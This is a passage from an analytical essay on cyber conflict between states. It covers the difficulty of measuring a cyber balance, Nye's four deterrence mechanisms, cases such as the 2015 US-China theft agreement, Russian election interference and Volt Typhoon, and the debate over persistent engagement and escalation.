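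Exchange models went further and estimated how many weapons would survive a surprise attack. Suppose one side fires two warheads at each of 100 missile silos, and each warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its silo. Each silo has a 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, chance of surviving both, so about nine missiles remain for retaliation. Analysts could estimate the 70 per cent from the warhead's accuracy and yield and the silo's strength, in the early years often with a slide rule. They counted the silos from satellite photographs. They argued fiercely over accuracy and yield, but they knew both to well within a factor of ten.

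Cyberattacks have no blast radius, and Geist argues that analysts can model their effects only with a dependency graph, a map of which parts of a system rely on which others. At a port, for example, the cranes may depend on a scheduling computer, which depends on a login server. Because effects unfold over time, the model needs a separate entry for every machine at every moment, and each machine may react differently depending on what it is doing. Disabling the login server might stop forty cranes, or none if the operators can work from paper, so one missing link in the map could completely change the predicted damage.

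The map would also go out of date quickly, because cyber weapons can appear or expire overnight, whereas new missiles took years to appear. To model an attack on itself, a government would have to catalogue its own weaknesses, and Geist thinks that a leak of even part of the catalogue would do enormous damage.

Geist expects cyber models to help with planning particular campaigns, and Cold War analysts used similar graphs to study whether American military communications would survive an attack. His objection is mostly that analysts lack information, so full and continuous disclosure would largely answer it. An analyst could then simulate a given attack on a given day. Geist also concedes that analysts using the missile models had to assign values to some variables without any real-world justification.

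### An example with a grid and a port

Perfect information would not solve the problem that Slayton identified. Suppose state A has hackers inside the control network of state B's electricity grid, with a 50 per cent chance of causing a two-day blackout. B's hackers have a 50 per cent chance of closing A's ports for a week. Both governments know all of this. The table multiplies each chance by the damage, in billions of dollars.

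| Situation | Expected loss to B | Expected loss to A | Who seems ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade dispute in winter | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | A |
| The same dispute in summer, when a blackout does less harm | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | B |
| Winter crisis in which A must send troops by sea | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | B |
| Winter trade dispute after B replaces its grid's remote gateway | 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | B |

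The number of hackers on each side stays the same from the first row to the last. The two threats do not cancel out, because A's foothold in the grid does not keep B out of the ports.

An analyst could average the balance across every possible conflict, weighting each by its likelihood, but the two governments would have to agree on the weights and on how much each kind of harm matters. Slayton calls the benefits of cyber operations highly situational and subjective. If A thinks a naval crisis is very unlikely and B thinks it is likely, they would calculate different balances from the same facts. This is a serious problem if the purpose of measuring the balance is to stop rivals from disagreeing about it.

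### What analysts can compare

Organisations are easier to compare than outcomes. In his book *No Shortcuts*, Smeets says a military cyber force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. He told the Hear This Idea podcast that people matter most, and that a force needs lawyers, strategists and specialists in choosing targets as well as hackers. Valeriano also thinks talent often matters more than a state's current abilities.

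An inspector with full access could compare two forces under each of these headings, and some of the differences would be obvious. Russian units have years of practice against real networks in Ukraine. Some NATO countries' cyber commands include units that have never carried out a disruptive operation and can train only on a cyber range, an imitation network built for practice. Smeets partly blames the law for this, because a command that may not operate in peacetime, even to spy, has trouble recruiting, training and keeping good people. But his interviewer cautioned that Russia's failures in Ukraine do not show that its forces are weaker than NATO's, which have not faced the same test.

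Official bodies compare states too. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged that only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, could mount a cyberattack that threatened a government's control of its country. By 2018 the board had concluded, in another study quoted by the Cato Institute, that the United States had "fallen behind its competitors in the cyber domain". Intelligence agencies also rank foreign states by the danger they pose.

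Slayton's theory does not rule out such threat rankings, because they keep the target fixed. It makes sense to ask whether China or Iran is more dangerous to American networks, but the answer would not show how either would fare against India or how well either could protect itself. Published rankings that give each state a single cyber power score have no fixed target, so their compilers have to choose the weights themselves.

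Tests of AI systems also hold the target constant. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that British and American government evaluators tested several models on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. The Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. These results clearly rank the models' skill at attacking one weakly defended network. The think-tank report *Tipping the Scales* (2025) likewise holds that the advantage AI gives to attack or defence can be measured, though it varies from tool to tool. *Sovereign by necessity* applies Slayton's theory to these systems and suggests that well-funded defenders may gain from them while poorer organisations and states fall behind. The same models could therefore help the defender in one pair of states and the attacker in another.

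An analyst can rank one state above another overall when it is better placed against every target that matters, because the weight given to each target then makes no difference. The United States is probably ahead of most small countries in this sense. The United States and China presumably each have footholds that the other lacks, and their order depends on which networks an analyst counts and when.

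Officials with access to secrets can disagree even on narrower questions, such as how well a single campaign worked. After the American cyber campaign against the Islamic State group, the former defence secretary Ash Carter argued that the military had offered few cyber options, and that these were often not very effective. Some generals thought the campaign had worked very well, especially against the group's propaganda. Smeets suspects that Carter's and the generals' jobs influenced their judgements, since a general in charge of cyber operations has more reason to rate them highly than an official deciding whether to use them.

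## Have threats deterred cyber attacks?

Governments have tried to deter cyberattacks for decades without agreeing on who is ahead. Americans began warning of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in the 1990s, and in 2012 the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, said that attackers could shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. No state has done so, but over the same period foreign hackers have stolen American companies' designs, taken a political party's emails and hidden code in the networks of power and water utilities.

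The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), treats deterring armed attacks and deterring lesser cyber operations as different problems. In the view he describes, a cyber operation counts as an armed attack if it destroys property or injures or kills people, whatever instrument the attacker used. Most operations fall below that level, in what strategists call the grey zone. Nye quotes Jon Lindsay, co-author of *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, who thinks "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else".

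Whether a cyber attack counts as a use of force is partly a political judgment. Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, which seems to qualify, but Iran did not respond with open force. Some analysts believe it retaliated against the United States by flooding American banks' websites with traffic.

### Four reasons not to attack

Nye defines deterrence broadly, as making someone believe that an action will do them more harm than good, and he identifies four mechanisms. The two classical ones are punishment and denial. The third is entanglement, which means that an attacker would hurt itself by hurting the victim, for instance because their economies depend on each other. The fourth is norms, which are shared expectations about conduct, and a state that breaks them loses standing. Some scholars would not call entanglement and norms deterrence, but Nye thinks this is mainly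 a disagreement about words.

All four fit into one comparison. An attack looks worthwhile to a government if

sG > aP + E + R

where s is the chance that the attack succeeds and G is the gain if it does, a is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates, P is the cost of that retaliation, E is the damage the attacker does to itself, and R is the cost to its reputation. Denial lowers s, and the other mechanisms raise the terms on the right.

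Suppose an attack on the American power grid has a 60 per cent chance of success and would be worth 100 points to the attacker, so the expected gain is 60. The attacker sees a 25 per cent chance of retaliation that would do 80 points of damage, an expected loss of 20, and expects to lose another 5 in reputation. A large trading partner would also lose 50 from the damage to the American economy. Its expected losses total 75, so it holds back. An isolated state facing the same threat of retaliation would lose only 2 in trade. Its expected losses total 27, so it attacks.

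Nye gives an example of officials weighing entanglement, the harm an attack would do to the attacker's own interests, although it involved money rather than computers. In 2009 the Chinese military urged its government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out that the sale would cost China heavily too, and the government sided with the bank.

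| Mechanism | Must the victim know who attacked? | Who is most likely to hold back | Who is least likely to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Yes | States and criminals who expect the victim to identify them | Attackers who expect to stay hidden |
| Denial | No | Criminals and small states | Major intelligence agencies |
| Entanglement | No | Major trading states such as China | Isolated states such as North Korea |
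| Norms | To some degree | Major states | Rogue states |

A state can punish a cyber attack without launching one of its own. Nye cites RAND analyst Martin Libicki's ladder of responses, which runs from diplomatic and economic measures through cyber operations to physical and finally nuclear force. Identifying the attacker is often harder than choosing the response. Many people blamed Russia for the theft of data on 76 million JPMorgan Chase customers, but in 2015 the US Justice Department charged a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

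Proving who carried out an attack can also mean revealing intelligence sources. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, it withheld much of its evidence, and many technical experts were sceptical. The doubts eased after the press reported that American intelligence had been inside North Korean networks, but the leak exposed a valuable source. A government that wants to punish an attack publicly may therefore face a version of the disclosure problem, even if it does not intend to use a cyber weapon.

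A victim can punish an attacker without identifying them by publishing the attack code. Everyone can then patch the flaw, and an attacker who relied on an expensive zero-day can no longer use it against anyone who does.

### Acts of war

Nye lists prominent attacks between 2007 and 2016, including the disruption of Estonia's internet, Stuxnet, the destruction of data on Saudi Aramco's workstations and the blackout in western Ukraine. He accepts that each could count as a failure of deterrence, but judges that all had modest effects on national security. The attacks he considers easiest to deter, such as a major power's surprise attack that blacks out a rival's cities, have not happened. The threatened retaliation for such attacks is also severe. In 2013 the Defense Science Board described nuclear weapons as the ultimate response on the escalation ladder.

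The former CIA director Michael Hayden has said that he does not really worry about a competitor like China doing catastrophic damage to infrastructure, and worries more about weaker "renegade" states with nothing to lose. Iran came closer to this description in 2026, after the United States had used military force against it. According to *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren 2026), at least 12 American states reported attacks in July on the industrial controllers that water utilities use. Operators in several states reportedly lost control of their systems, and water pressure fell. In August *The Telegraph* reported that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days. These attacks are evidence that threats deter a government less when it is already under attack, though they did far less damage than the national blackout that Panetta described.

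It is hard to say why no cyber attack has caused a national blackout. An analyst sees nothing happen whether a rival fears retaliation or never had a reason to attack. The rival may also have broken in already, undetected, and be saving its access for a war. Nye says that crediting deterrence in any particular case requires carefully reconstructing what would have happened without it.

A simple calculation shows how little the absence of major attacks can establish. Suppose an analyst initially considers three accounts of a rival equally likely, then sees ten years without a major attack.

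| Account of the rival | Chance of a major attack each year | Chance of ten quiet years | Analyst's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to attack, but threats hold it back | 2% | 82% | 47% |
| Has no reason to attack in peacetime | 1% | 90% | 52% |
| Wants to attack, and threats have no effect | 30% | 3% | under 2% |

Ten years without a cyber attack nearly rule out the possibility that a rival wants to attack and is not afraid to, but they give almost no evidence about whether the rival is afraid to attack or has no interest in attacking. Another ten years would not help much.

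Insiders sometimes explain a decision not to attack with reasons that do not depend on what the enemy could do in return. The United States did not use cyber weapons against Iraqi air defences in 2003 or Libyan ones in 2011. Former officials told Nye and others that the laws of war, and doubts about whether commanders could tell promptly if an attack had worked, may have discouraged their use.

Even an attack that happened can be hard to recognise. President Trump and others said a cyberattack caused the power cuts during the American operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Experts quoted in *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) thought that hackers might have played a part, but that the visible physical attacks alone could explain the outages.

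Better evidence comes from cases in which a government threatened a rival over ongoing activity, because analysts can then check whether that activity changed. Most of these cases are in the grey zone.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial theft

The United States has long accepted that states spy on one another, but it objected to Chinese state hackers stealing trade secrets for the benefit of Chinese companies. The American government said it did not spy for commercial advantage. China rejected the distinction and treated all such activity as ordinary espionage.

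In May 2014 the United States indicted five officers of the People's Liberation Army for stealing intellectual property. At first this seemed to backfire, because China boycotted a joint committee on cyber issues that the two governments had agreed to set up. In the summer of 2015, shortly before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington, American officials made it known that they were considering economic sanctions. On 25 September, Xi and President Obama promised that their governments would not hack to steal intellectual property for economic advantage, or knowingly help anyone else to do so. China had previously refused to distinguish this kind of theft from other spying, and Nye credits the indictments and the threat of sanctions with the change.

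Whether the hackers changed their behaviour is less certain. By April 2016 the *Financial Times* was reporting a decline in Chinese hacking of American companies. In June the security company FireEye published its own count, which showed a decline beginning in mid-2014, more than a year before the summit. That timing fits the indictments better than the threat of sanctions. It also fits Xi's campaign against corruption and his plans to reorganise the army, both of which gave officers reasons to stop hacking on the side. But FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so a move to quieter methods would have looked like a decline.

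Some later evidence supports this. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two men over a long hacking campaign against technology companies and the firms that manage their networks, and said the men worked with China's Ministry of State Security. American officials said the campaign broke China's promise. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) described Chinese cyber activity as stealthier, more agile and more dangerous than before.

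The threats of 2014 and 2015 probably won a real concession in China's stated position and may have contributed to a lull in its hacking, but they did not end commercial theft. Optimists quoted by Nye still valued China's promise because it gave the United States a clear standard to hold China to. Enforcing that standard was awkward because American trade officials disliked mixing hacking with trade negotiations, and some companies feared reprisals and preferred to accept stolen secrets as a normal part of doing business.

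### Russia and the 2016 election

American officials had less time to act in 2016. Russian intelligence had already stolen emails from the Democratic Party, and WikiLeaks had begun publishing them in July. In September, Obama reportedly warned President Putin in person. Eight days before the presidential election, the United States reportedly sent another warning over a hotline that the two countries had set up in 2013 for serious cyber incidents.

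Russian hacking then seemed to slow, and the Obama administration called this a success for deterrence. Critics replied that Russia had already achieved its main goals, which could equally explain the slowdown. Both could be right, since the warnings may have discouraged interference with voting systems while doing nothing about emails that were already public.

The visible punishment came after the election, on 29 December, when Obama expelled 35 Russian officials whom he described as intelligence operatives, closed two Russian-owned compounds and imposed sanctions on two intelligence agencies. By then the measures could at most discourage a repeat.

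The evidence from the 2020 presidential election is mixed. US intelligence agencies concluded in 2021 that Russia had again tried to influence American voters but, unlike in 2016, had not made a persistent effort to get into election infrastructure. Punishment may have contributed to that change, and so may denial, since states had spent the intervening years securing their voting systems. Russia may also have concluded that propaganda took less effort. Nye had already doubted that threats would work well against election interference, remarking that electoral processes had proved harder to protect than electrical ones.

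### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft and the American government disclosed that Volt Typhoon, the Chinese state hacking group behind the intrusions on Guam, was inside American infrastructure. According to a joint advisory in February 2024, the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. It must therefore have gained that access before 2020, while the United States was making the threats that supposedly prevent blackouts. The CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* adds that the group got into American military installations overseas. Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's senior civilian official for cyber policy, told Congress in April that China was still placing disruptive capabilities in American infrastructure.

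Getting China to give up Volt Typhoon's footholds is harder than deterring it from causing a blackout. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to stop a rival from starting something, from compellence, which aims to make it stop something it is already doing. China can comply with a deterrent threat by doing nothing, but to comply with a compellent one it would have to abandon footholds that took years to build, and nobody could confirm that it had. The footholds may also serve as a threat. Nye wondered whether Russia and China meant the United States to find earlier malware in its power grid, as a reminder of how they might retaliate if it attacked them.

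American agencies have mostly tried to remove the intruders' tools. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's permission, had deleted Volt Typhoon's malware from hundreds of privately owned routers in the United States. Most were old models that no longer received security updates, and the hackers had sent their traffic through them so that it seemed to come from American homes and small businesses. The FBI also blocked the malware from reconnecting, but the block ended when an owner restarted the router, which could then be infected again.

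Similar operations followed against other Chinese groups. In September 2024 the FBI took over a network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices that a Chinese company had built, and in January 2025 it announced that it had deleted a spying tool from about 4,200 American computers. These operations work by denial more than by punishment. The attacker loses some equipment and time but keeps its hackers, exploits and knowledge of American networks.

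In *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report from the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren, Segal and Doshi conclude that American efforts at deterrence have not changed China's behaviour, and that offensive operations have disrupted individual campaigns without meaningfully reducing China's capacity. They still want more court-authorised takedowns, alongside sanctions, export controls and joint measures with allies. They also want to make technology companies liable for selling insecure products. Even if the government adopts all of their proposals, they expect China to keep getting into American systems.

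Their verdict is well supported for pre-positioning, but it does not settle whether threats have stopped China from using its footholds. Answering that would require a blackout or some sign that China had considered one. Threats failed to remove the footholds, but they may be a reason China has not used them, or China may see no point in using them before a war.

### The 2026 strategies

The White House cyber strategy of 6 March 2026 lists "shaping adversary behavior" first among its six priorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that month that adversaries' "risk calculus" did not seem correctly calibrated, according to GovCIO Media's *U.S. Cyber Strategy Aims to Reset Adversaries’ Risk Calculus Amid Iran Threats* (2026). His remark is an official admission that existing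 threats were not working well enough. Commentators in RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful* describe the remedy as disrupting opponents before they can act, which is related to persistent engagement, the doctrine the US military adopted in 2018.

The White House also claimed that American capabilities were beyond what the rest of the world could imagine. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran* objects that China has become a peer competitor, and that the strategy does not mention it. Neither claim rests on evidence that outsiders could check. An American official who believed the first would expect a confrontation to go very differently than one who believed the second.

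The Pentagon planned its own strategy to turn the White House document into military priorities. On 2 September 2026, Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* described it as the department's first overarching cyber framework since 2023. Its three priorities would be integrating cyber operations into every kind of warfare, gaining an advantage over adversaries, and reorganising the military's cyber forces. A contractor's job advertisement mentioned an action plan with about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort.

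It is unclear whether the Pentagon has published the strategy. Otto's account of remarks on 22 September by Sutton, whose office wrote it, does not mention a release. Sutton told a conference that her single priority was to give the president and the defence secretary more cyber options, including some below the level of armed conflict, and that "the demand far exceeds the supply". More options would help with punishment and disruption, but denial depends on other agencies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat* points out that the government has cut the budget and staff of one of them, CISA, the civilian agency that helps to protect American infrastructure.

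### Rules about conduct, not arsenals

Governments have also tried to agree on limits. In July 2015 a group of experts appointed by UN member states recommended voluntary norms for peacetime. The most important, which the United States had promoted, is that a state should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure or impair the services it provides. Under other norms, states should leave one another's computer emergency teams alone and help with investigations. G20 leaders endorsed the group's report, and in 2021 a working group open to every UN member reaffirmed the norms.

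None of these norms limits what a state may own. Neither does the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi, which restricts theft according to its purpose and lets both governments keep any exploit or foothold. Nuclear treaties, by contrast, limit the number of missiles and warheads. A 1925 treaty banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, and later treaties banned possessing them.

Nye gives several reasons why cyber agreements can't do the same. The difference between a weapon and a harmless program may be a single line of code, and the same program can be either, depending on who runs it. Software that wipes a lost phone can also destroy a company's records. Inspectors could almost never verify that a state had no stockpile, and a state that had destroyed its stockpile could quickly rebuild it. Inspections would also run into the disclosure problem.

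Targets are easier to regulate because the victims of an attack on a hospital or a power station can describe it. A norm also gives other governments a justification for punishment, and the Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* argues that holding states accountable for breaking agreed rules would itself help deter attacks. But the victim still has to establish who was responsible. For commercial theft, it also has to show who benefited, which is difficult when a stolen engine design could serve both an airline and an air force.

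The infrastructure norm fits Volt Typhoon especially badly. Code that sits unused in a water company's network has not damaged or impaired anything, so China could keep its footholds without clearly breaking the norm. If it used them in a war, the laws of armed conflict would apply instead of the peacetime norm.

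## Why has cyber conflict stayed limited without a known balance?

Under Fearon's bargaining theory, it seems surprising that cyber conflict has stayed limited. Governments that disagree about who would win have less room to settle, and rivals find it especially hard to agree on each other's cyber power. Their hackers are also constantly at work. Joshi (2026), in *Why the old approach to cyberattacks no longer works*, notes that the July 2026 manipulation of American industrial controllers affected energy and municipal systems as well as water utilities. Cyberattacks on the refrigeration units of several stores left staff at a Stockholm supermarket cleaning out freezers in early November. Yet nobody has traced a war to a cyber operation, and RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* finds persistent low-level activity but no "catastrophic nationwide cyber attack".

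### How rivals respond to being hacked

The political scientists Ryan Maness, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen maintain a dataset of known cyber operations between rival states. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen 2019) uses it to study 272 major operations between 2000 and 2016. Of these, 148 were espionage, 89 were disruptions such as flooding a website with traffic, and 35 damaged or destroyed part of a target's systems.

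The victim hit back in cyberspace within a year in only 89 cases, or about a third. In 54 of those the response was minor, such as defacing a website. Most of the other 35 were American counterstrikes against repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. Responses were rarely more severe than the original attack. Attackers also gained little, since only 11 operations led to even a temporary political concession. In all 11, the attacker had used other means as well, such as sanctions or military threats.

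The dataset misses operations that nobody discovered, and it counts a secret reply as no reply. Rivals may therefore exchange cyber operations more often than these figures suggest. But governments can't easily hide a war, so the missing data do little to weaken the main finding that none of these exchanges led to war. A more serious limitation is that the data contain few severe crises between major powers.

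### Surveys and war games

Experiments let researchers simulate crises that have not happened. For the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), Jensen and Valeriano surveyed about 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents advised the fictional state of Green in a crisis with Purple, a nuclear-armed rival with which it had a territorial dispute. The crisis began with a cyber incident for only some respondents, and only some could choose cyber operations in response.

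Adding the three countries' answers together gives these results:

| How the crisis began | Cyber responses available? | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incident | Yes | 45% | 44% | 11% |
| Cyber incident | No | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| Other incident | Yes | 47% | 43% | 10% |
| Other incident | No | 45% | 44% | 11% |

The rows are almost identical. Nationality mattered much more, as 16 per cent of Russians chose to escalate, compared with 10 per cent of Americans and 5.5 per cent of Israelis. Jensen and Valeriano conclude that cyber operations offer leaders an "offramp" from a crisis, but the combined figures support only the weaker claim that they did not make people more likely to escalate.

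The better evidence for an offramp is what people chose within each category. Among those who wanted a proportional response, 243 chose a show of military force when they had no cyber options, but only 158 did when they had them. Cyber operations may have replaced some military threats, although adding any new options would also have drawn people away from the existing ones. An essay from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, objects that claims about de-escalation are extrapolations, because the studies were not designed to test what cyber operations do in a military crisis.

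Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans about attacks that caused the same harm by different means. People were far more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one. Kreps and Schneider concluded that the public sees a sharp dividing line, or firebreak, between cyber and physical conflict.

War games have mostly produced similar caution. The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, reported games in which players representing China's leaders preferred to gather intelligence and wait. In a follow-up survey of 800 people, about 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose mild diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent chose offensive cyber operations. Schneider also studied war games that American officials played from 2011 to 2016. The officials used offensive cyber weapons only after conventional strikes had begun, partly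 because they feared nuclear escalation. Gartzke and Lindsay mention an exception, an Israeli war game of a regional crisis in which the United States and Russia nearly clashed.

Players and survey respondents do not face real consequences, and most respondents will never advise a president. President Trump's views seem to have shifted. In 2017, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, he told his homeland security adviser that "you and your cyber" would get him into a war. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, he called off air strikes that might have killed about 150 people. He approved a cyber operation instead, and Iran did not respond with force.

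### Ukraine since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 showed how a leading cyber power behaves in a major war. About an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the American company Viasat owned and the Ukrainian military used. The damage spread across Europe, and a German manufacturer lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. In October 2022 Sandworm, the Russian military hacking group, caused a power cut in Ukraine while missiles were striking the grid. In December 2023 hackers shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million customers.

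Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine did far less lasting harm than its missiles and drones, which destroyed power stations and substations. Ukrainian engineers can restore a wiped server from a backup, but they have to rebuild a destroyed transformer or import a new one.

The war in Ukraine offers some evidence about whether cyber operations spread wars, but none about whether they start them, because Russia had decided to invade anyway. The Viasat attack affected NATO members, whose governments publicly blamed Russia but did not use force. In June 2022 the head of US Cyber Command said that his forces had conducted offensive operations in support of Ukraine, and Russia did not attack the United States. The small effects of these operations only partly explain this restraint, because the United States and Russia each had thousands of nuclear warheads and so already had a powerful reason to avoid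 fighting each other.

### Small effects and a tolerable uncertainty

One explanation for why cyber conflict has stayed limited is that its effects are usually small and reversible. If so, governments can badly misjudge the cyber balance and still be roughly right about who would win a war.

In the earlier example, each state would lose 10 points by fighting over a stake of 100, so under Fearon's formula a peaceful bargain exists as long as their estimates of A's chance of victory differ by less than 0.20. Suppose both governments judge from their visible forces that A has a 0.50 chance, but each secretly believes that its hackers improve its own chance by 0.03. A then puts its chance at 0.53, and B puts A's chance at 0.47. The gap of 0.06 leaves plenty of room for a bargain. If each believed its hackers added 0.15, the gap would be 0.30 and no bargain would be possible.

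There are good reasons to think that cyber weapons usually have little military value. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue that they are poor tools of escalation because they may not be ready when a crisis begins and their effects are uncertain and often limited. Maschmeyer's trilemma supports the same conclusion. Joshua Rovner sees most cyber competition as a contest between intelligence services, which governments treat differently from military competition.

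But a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks points out that low destructiveness can make cyber operations seem easier to launch as well as easier to absorb, which may be why governments conduct so many of them. The effects are also small partly because attackers choose targets and methods that keep them small, and a government that expected to lose a war might choose differently.

### When the pressure valve fails

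Healey and Jervis (2020) accept in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* that cyber operations have been stabilising so far, but argue that this depends on the situation. In relatively calm times, a cyber operation lets a leader respond to a provocation without killing anyone, which they call "pressure release". In November 2015, for example, Turkey shot down a Russian fighter, and Russia responded with economic threats while a wave of traffic hit Turkish government websites and state-owned banks.

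Healey and Jervis describe three ways this could change. Competition in cyberspace could itself spark a crisis, as states fight over systems their economies increasingly depend on. Frequent crises over other matters could tempt governments into more aggressive operations, which their rivals would no longer dismiss as a way of releasing tension. And if war seemed close, each side would have reason to use its cyber weapons early, because they work best as a surprise. They call this last change the "escalation inversion", because the weapons that helped prevent a war would now hasten it.

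Axelrod and Iliev's model of timing also suggests that a government might strike first on the eve of a war, because the stakes are seldom higher. It might do so even if it believed the two sides were evenly matched, because its weapons would be less useful a week later.

Healey and Jervis support their warning with evidence that cyber conflict has steadily intensified. Attacks have become more destructive, and the main American cyber command grew from 25 people in 1998 to more than 900 in 2011. Cyber Command's operational force alone had reached 6,200 by 2018. But the 1998 command handled only defence, so the growth in staff partly reflects a wider job. Healey and Jervis also drop the requirement, used by the RAND analyst Martin Libicki, that an incident must respond to another to count as escalation. Without that requirement, a general rise in hacking counts as escalation even if nobody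 is retaliating.

Recent events fit parts of their theory. Iran's attacks on water utilities in 2026 followed American military action, as the theory would predict when armed conflict becomes more likely. Russia's attack on Viasat came just before its invasion of Ukraine but did not push Russia into war. The theory's most important prediction, that cyber weapons would hasten a war neither side had yet chosen, remains untested because crises that could test it are rare.

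### Limits learned through constant contact

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett offer a third explanation, that rivals learn the limits by competing. Their theory of cyber persistence is the main intellectual basis for persistent engagement.

Computer networks connect every state to its rivals, and each has vulnerabilities that the others can exploit. *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, published in The National Interest, argues that a state's security therefore depends on keeping the initiative, by anticipating how rivals will exploit its weaknesses while exploiting theirs. Waiting for an attack and then threatening to punish it leaves the initiative with the attacker. According to the Lowy Institute's *Binary error*, a book by the same writers presents cyberspace as so unlike the nuclear and conventional worlds that concepts such as deterrence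 and coercion do not explain it.

Theorists argue that constant contact produces stability through tacit bargaining. A state steals data, disrupts a server or removes a rival's malware, then watches the reaction. Over many rounds, each side learns what the other will tolerate. Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that rivals have already tacitly agreed on upper and lower bounds for this competition, because they all want to pursue their interests without a war. For this to work, each side needs to know which actions would provoke a serious response, but not who is ahead.

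American policy moved towards this theory in 2018. President Obama's secret 2012 rules had required officials from several agencies to vet offensive operations. In August 2018 President Trump gave the military much more freedom to launch them. Cyber Command's new vision called for creating friction that would force adversaries to spend more on defence and attack less.

Valeriano and Jensen objected early on that conflict might become more dangerous if Cyber Command acted before an attack. Most American counterstrikes in their data were responses to intrusions that American operators had first watched and studied. A rival might see earlier action as an unprovoked offensive and respond more severely than before. No escalation of the kind they feared has become public since 2018, though cyber operations have continued to become more harmful.

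### Does disruption bring stability?

In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (September 2026), Healey and Snyder argue that eight years of persistent engagement have burdened adversaries without bringing stability. They see no obvious reduction in hostile activity and say the consequences of major campaigns keep getting worse. Cyber Command's reports to Congress list dozens of activities but no adversary that has backed down.

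They also doubt that rivals can learn limits in the way the theory requires. The obvious model for such learning is tit-for-tat, the strategy that did best in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament of repeated games. A player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. That works when both players know the rules and can recognise a hostile move, but cyber rivals often cannot. American intelligence agencies concluded that Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he saw the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore finance, and the Olympic doping scandal as American plots. If so, he was retaliating for moves that Washington did not think it had made.

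Different parts of a government can also send contradictory signals. Cyber Command might tolerate a Chinese intrusion as ordinary spying while the Justice Department indicts the spies. Chinese officials then have to guess which response represents American policy.

Whether the competition stays limited depends partly on what the rivals want. In what Healey and Snyder call balanced competition, neither side seeks or expects overall dominance, so each can decide for itself that escalation is not worth it. In a competition for dominance, both sides still want to avoid escalation but hope to shift the balance decisively. Losing would be damaging, so each has more reason to take risks before giving way. The theory of cyber persistence is closer to the first model, but American officials increasingly talk in terms of dominance. The Pentagon's senior cyber official has said that the United States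 "must dominate the cyber domain".

An unknown balance may make the second kind of competition harder to end. A government that wants dominance but can't tell whether it has achieved it can always believe that a little more effort will be enough. Healey and Snyder make a similar complaint about the doctrine, which has no test for failure because its answer to continued attacks is always to disrupt them harder.

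Their evidence is weaker than their argument, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without American operations. They point out that one of the steepest declines in hostile activity followed political pressure on China rather than military operations. But that decline had several possible causes, and China's hacking later recovered.

In Lawfare's *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder* (October 2026), Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett pointed to their theory's influence on the cyber strategies of numerous countries and on civilian agencies such as the FBI. That influence is not evidence that the doctrine reduces attacks, but they can fairly say that their book uses a different idea of stability. They consider cyberspace stable if the system as a whole holds together, however often states exploit individual networks, whereas Healey and Snyder expect stability to mean fewer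 or less severe attacks.

The record fits the theorists' description of a competition that stays short of war, but this was already true before 2018, so the 2018 doctrine cannot be the cause. The record also gives little support to the claim that more American operations will reduce hostile ones. The competition does not meet the full definition of strategic stability, because rivals have had strong reasons to keep racing for advantage, even though they have had little reason to start a war over cyberspace.

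### The dangerous exception

The argument so far assumes that a hidden cyber advantage would not change the outcome of a war very much. Gartzke and Lindsay examine a case in which it could. Nuclear command, control and communications systems warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to missiles, submarines and bombers. A state that secretly broke into these systems might be able to blind its rival or stop some of its weapons from launching.

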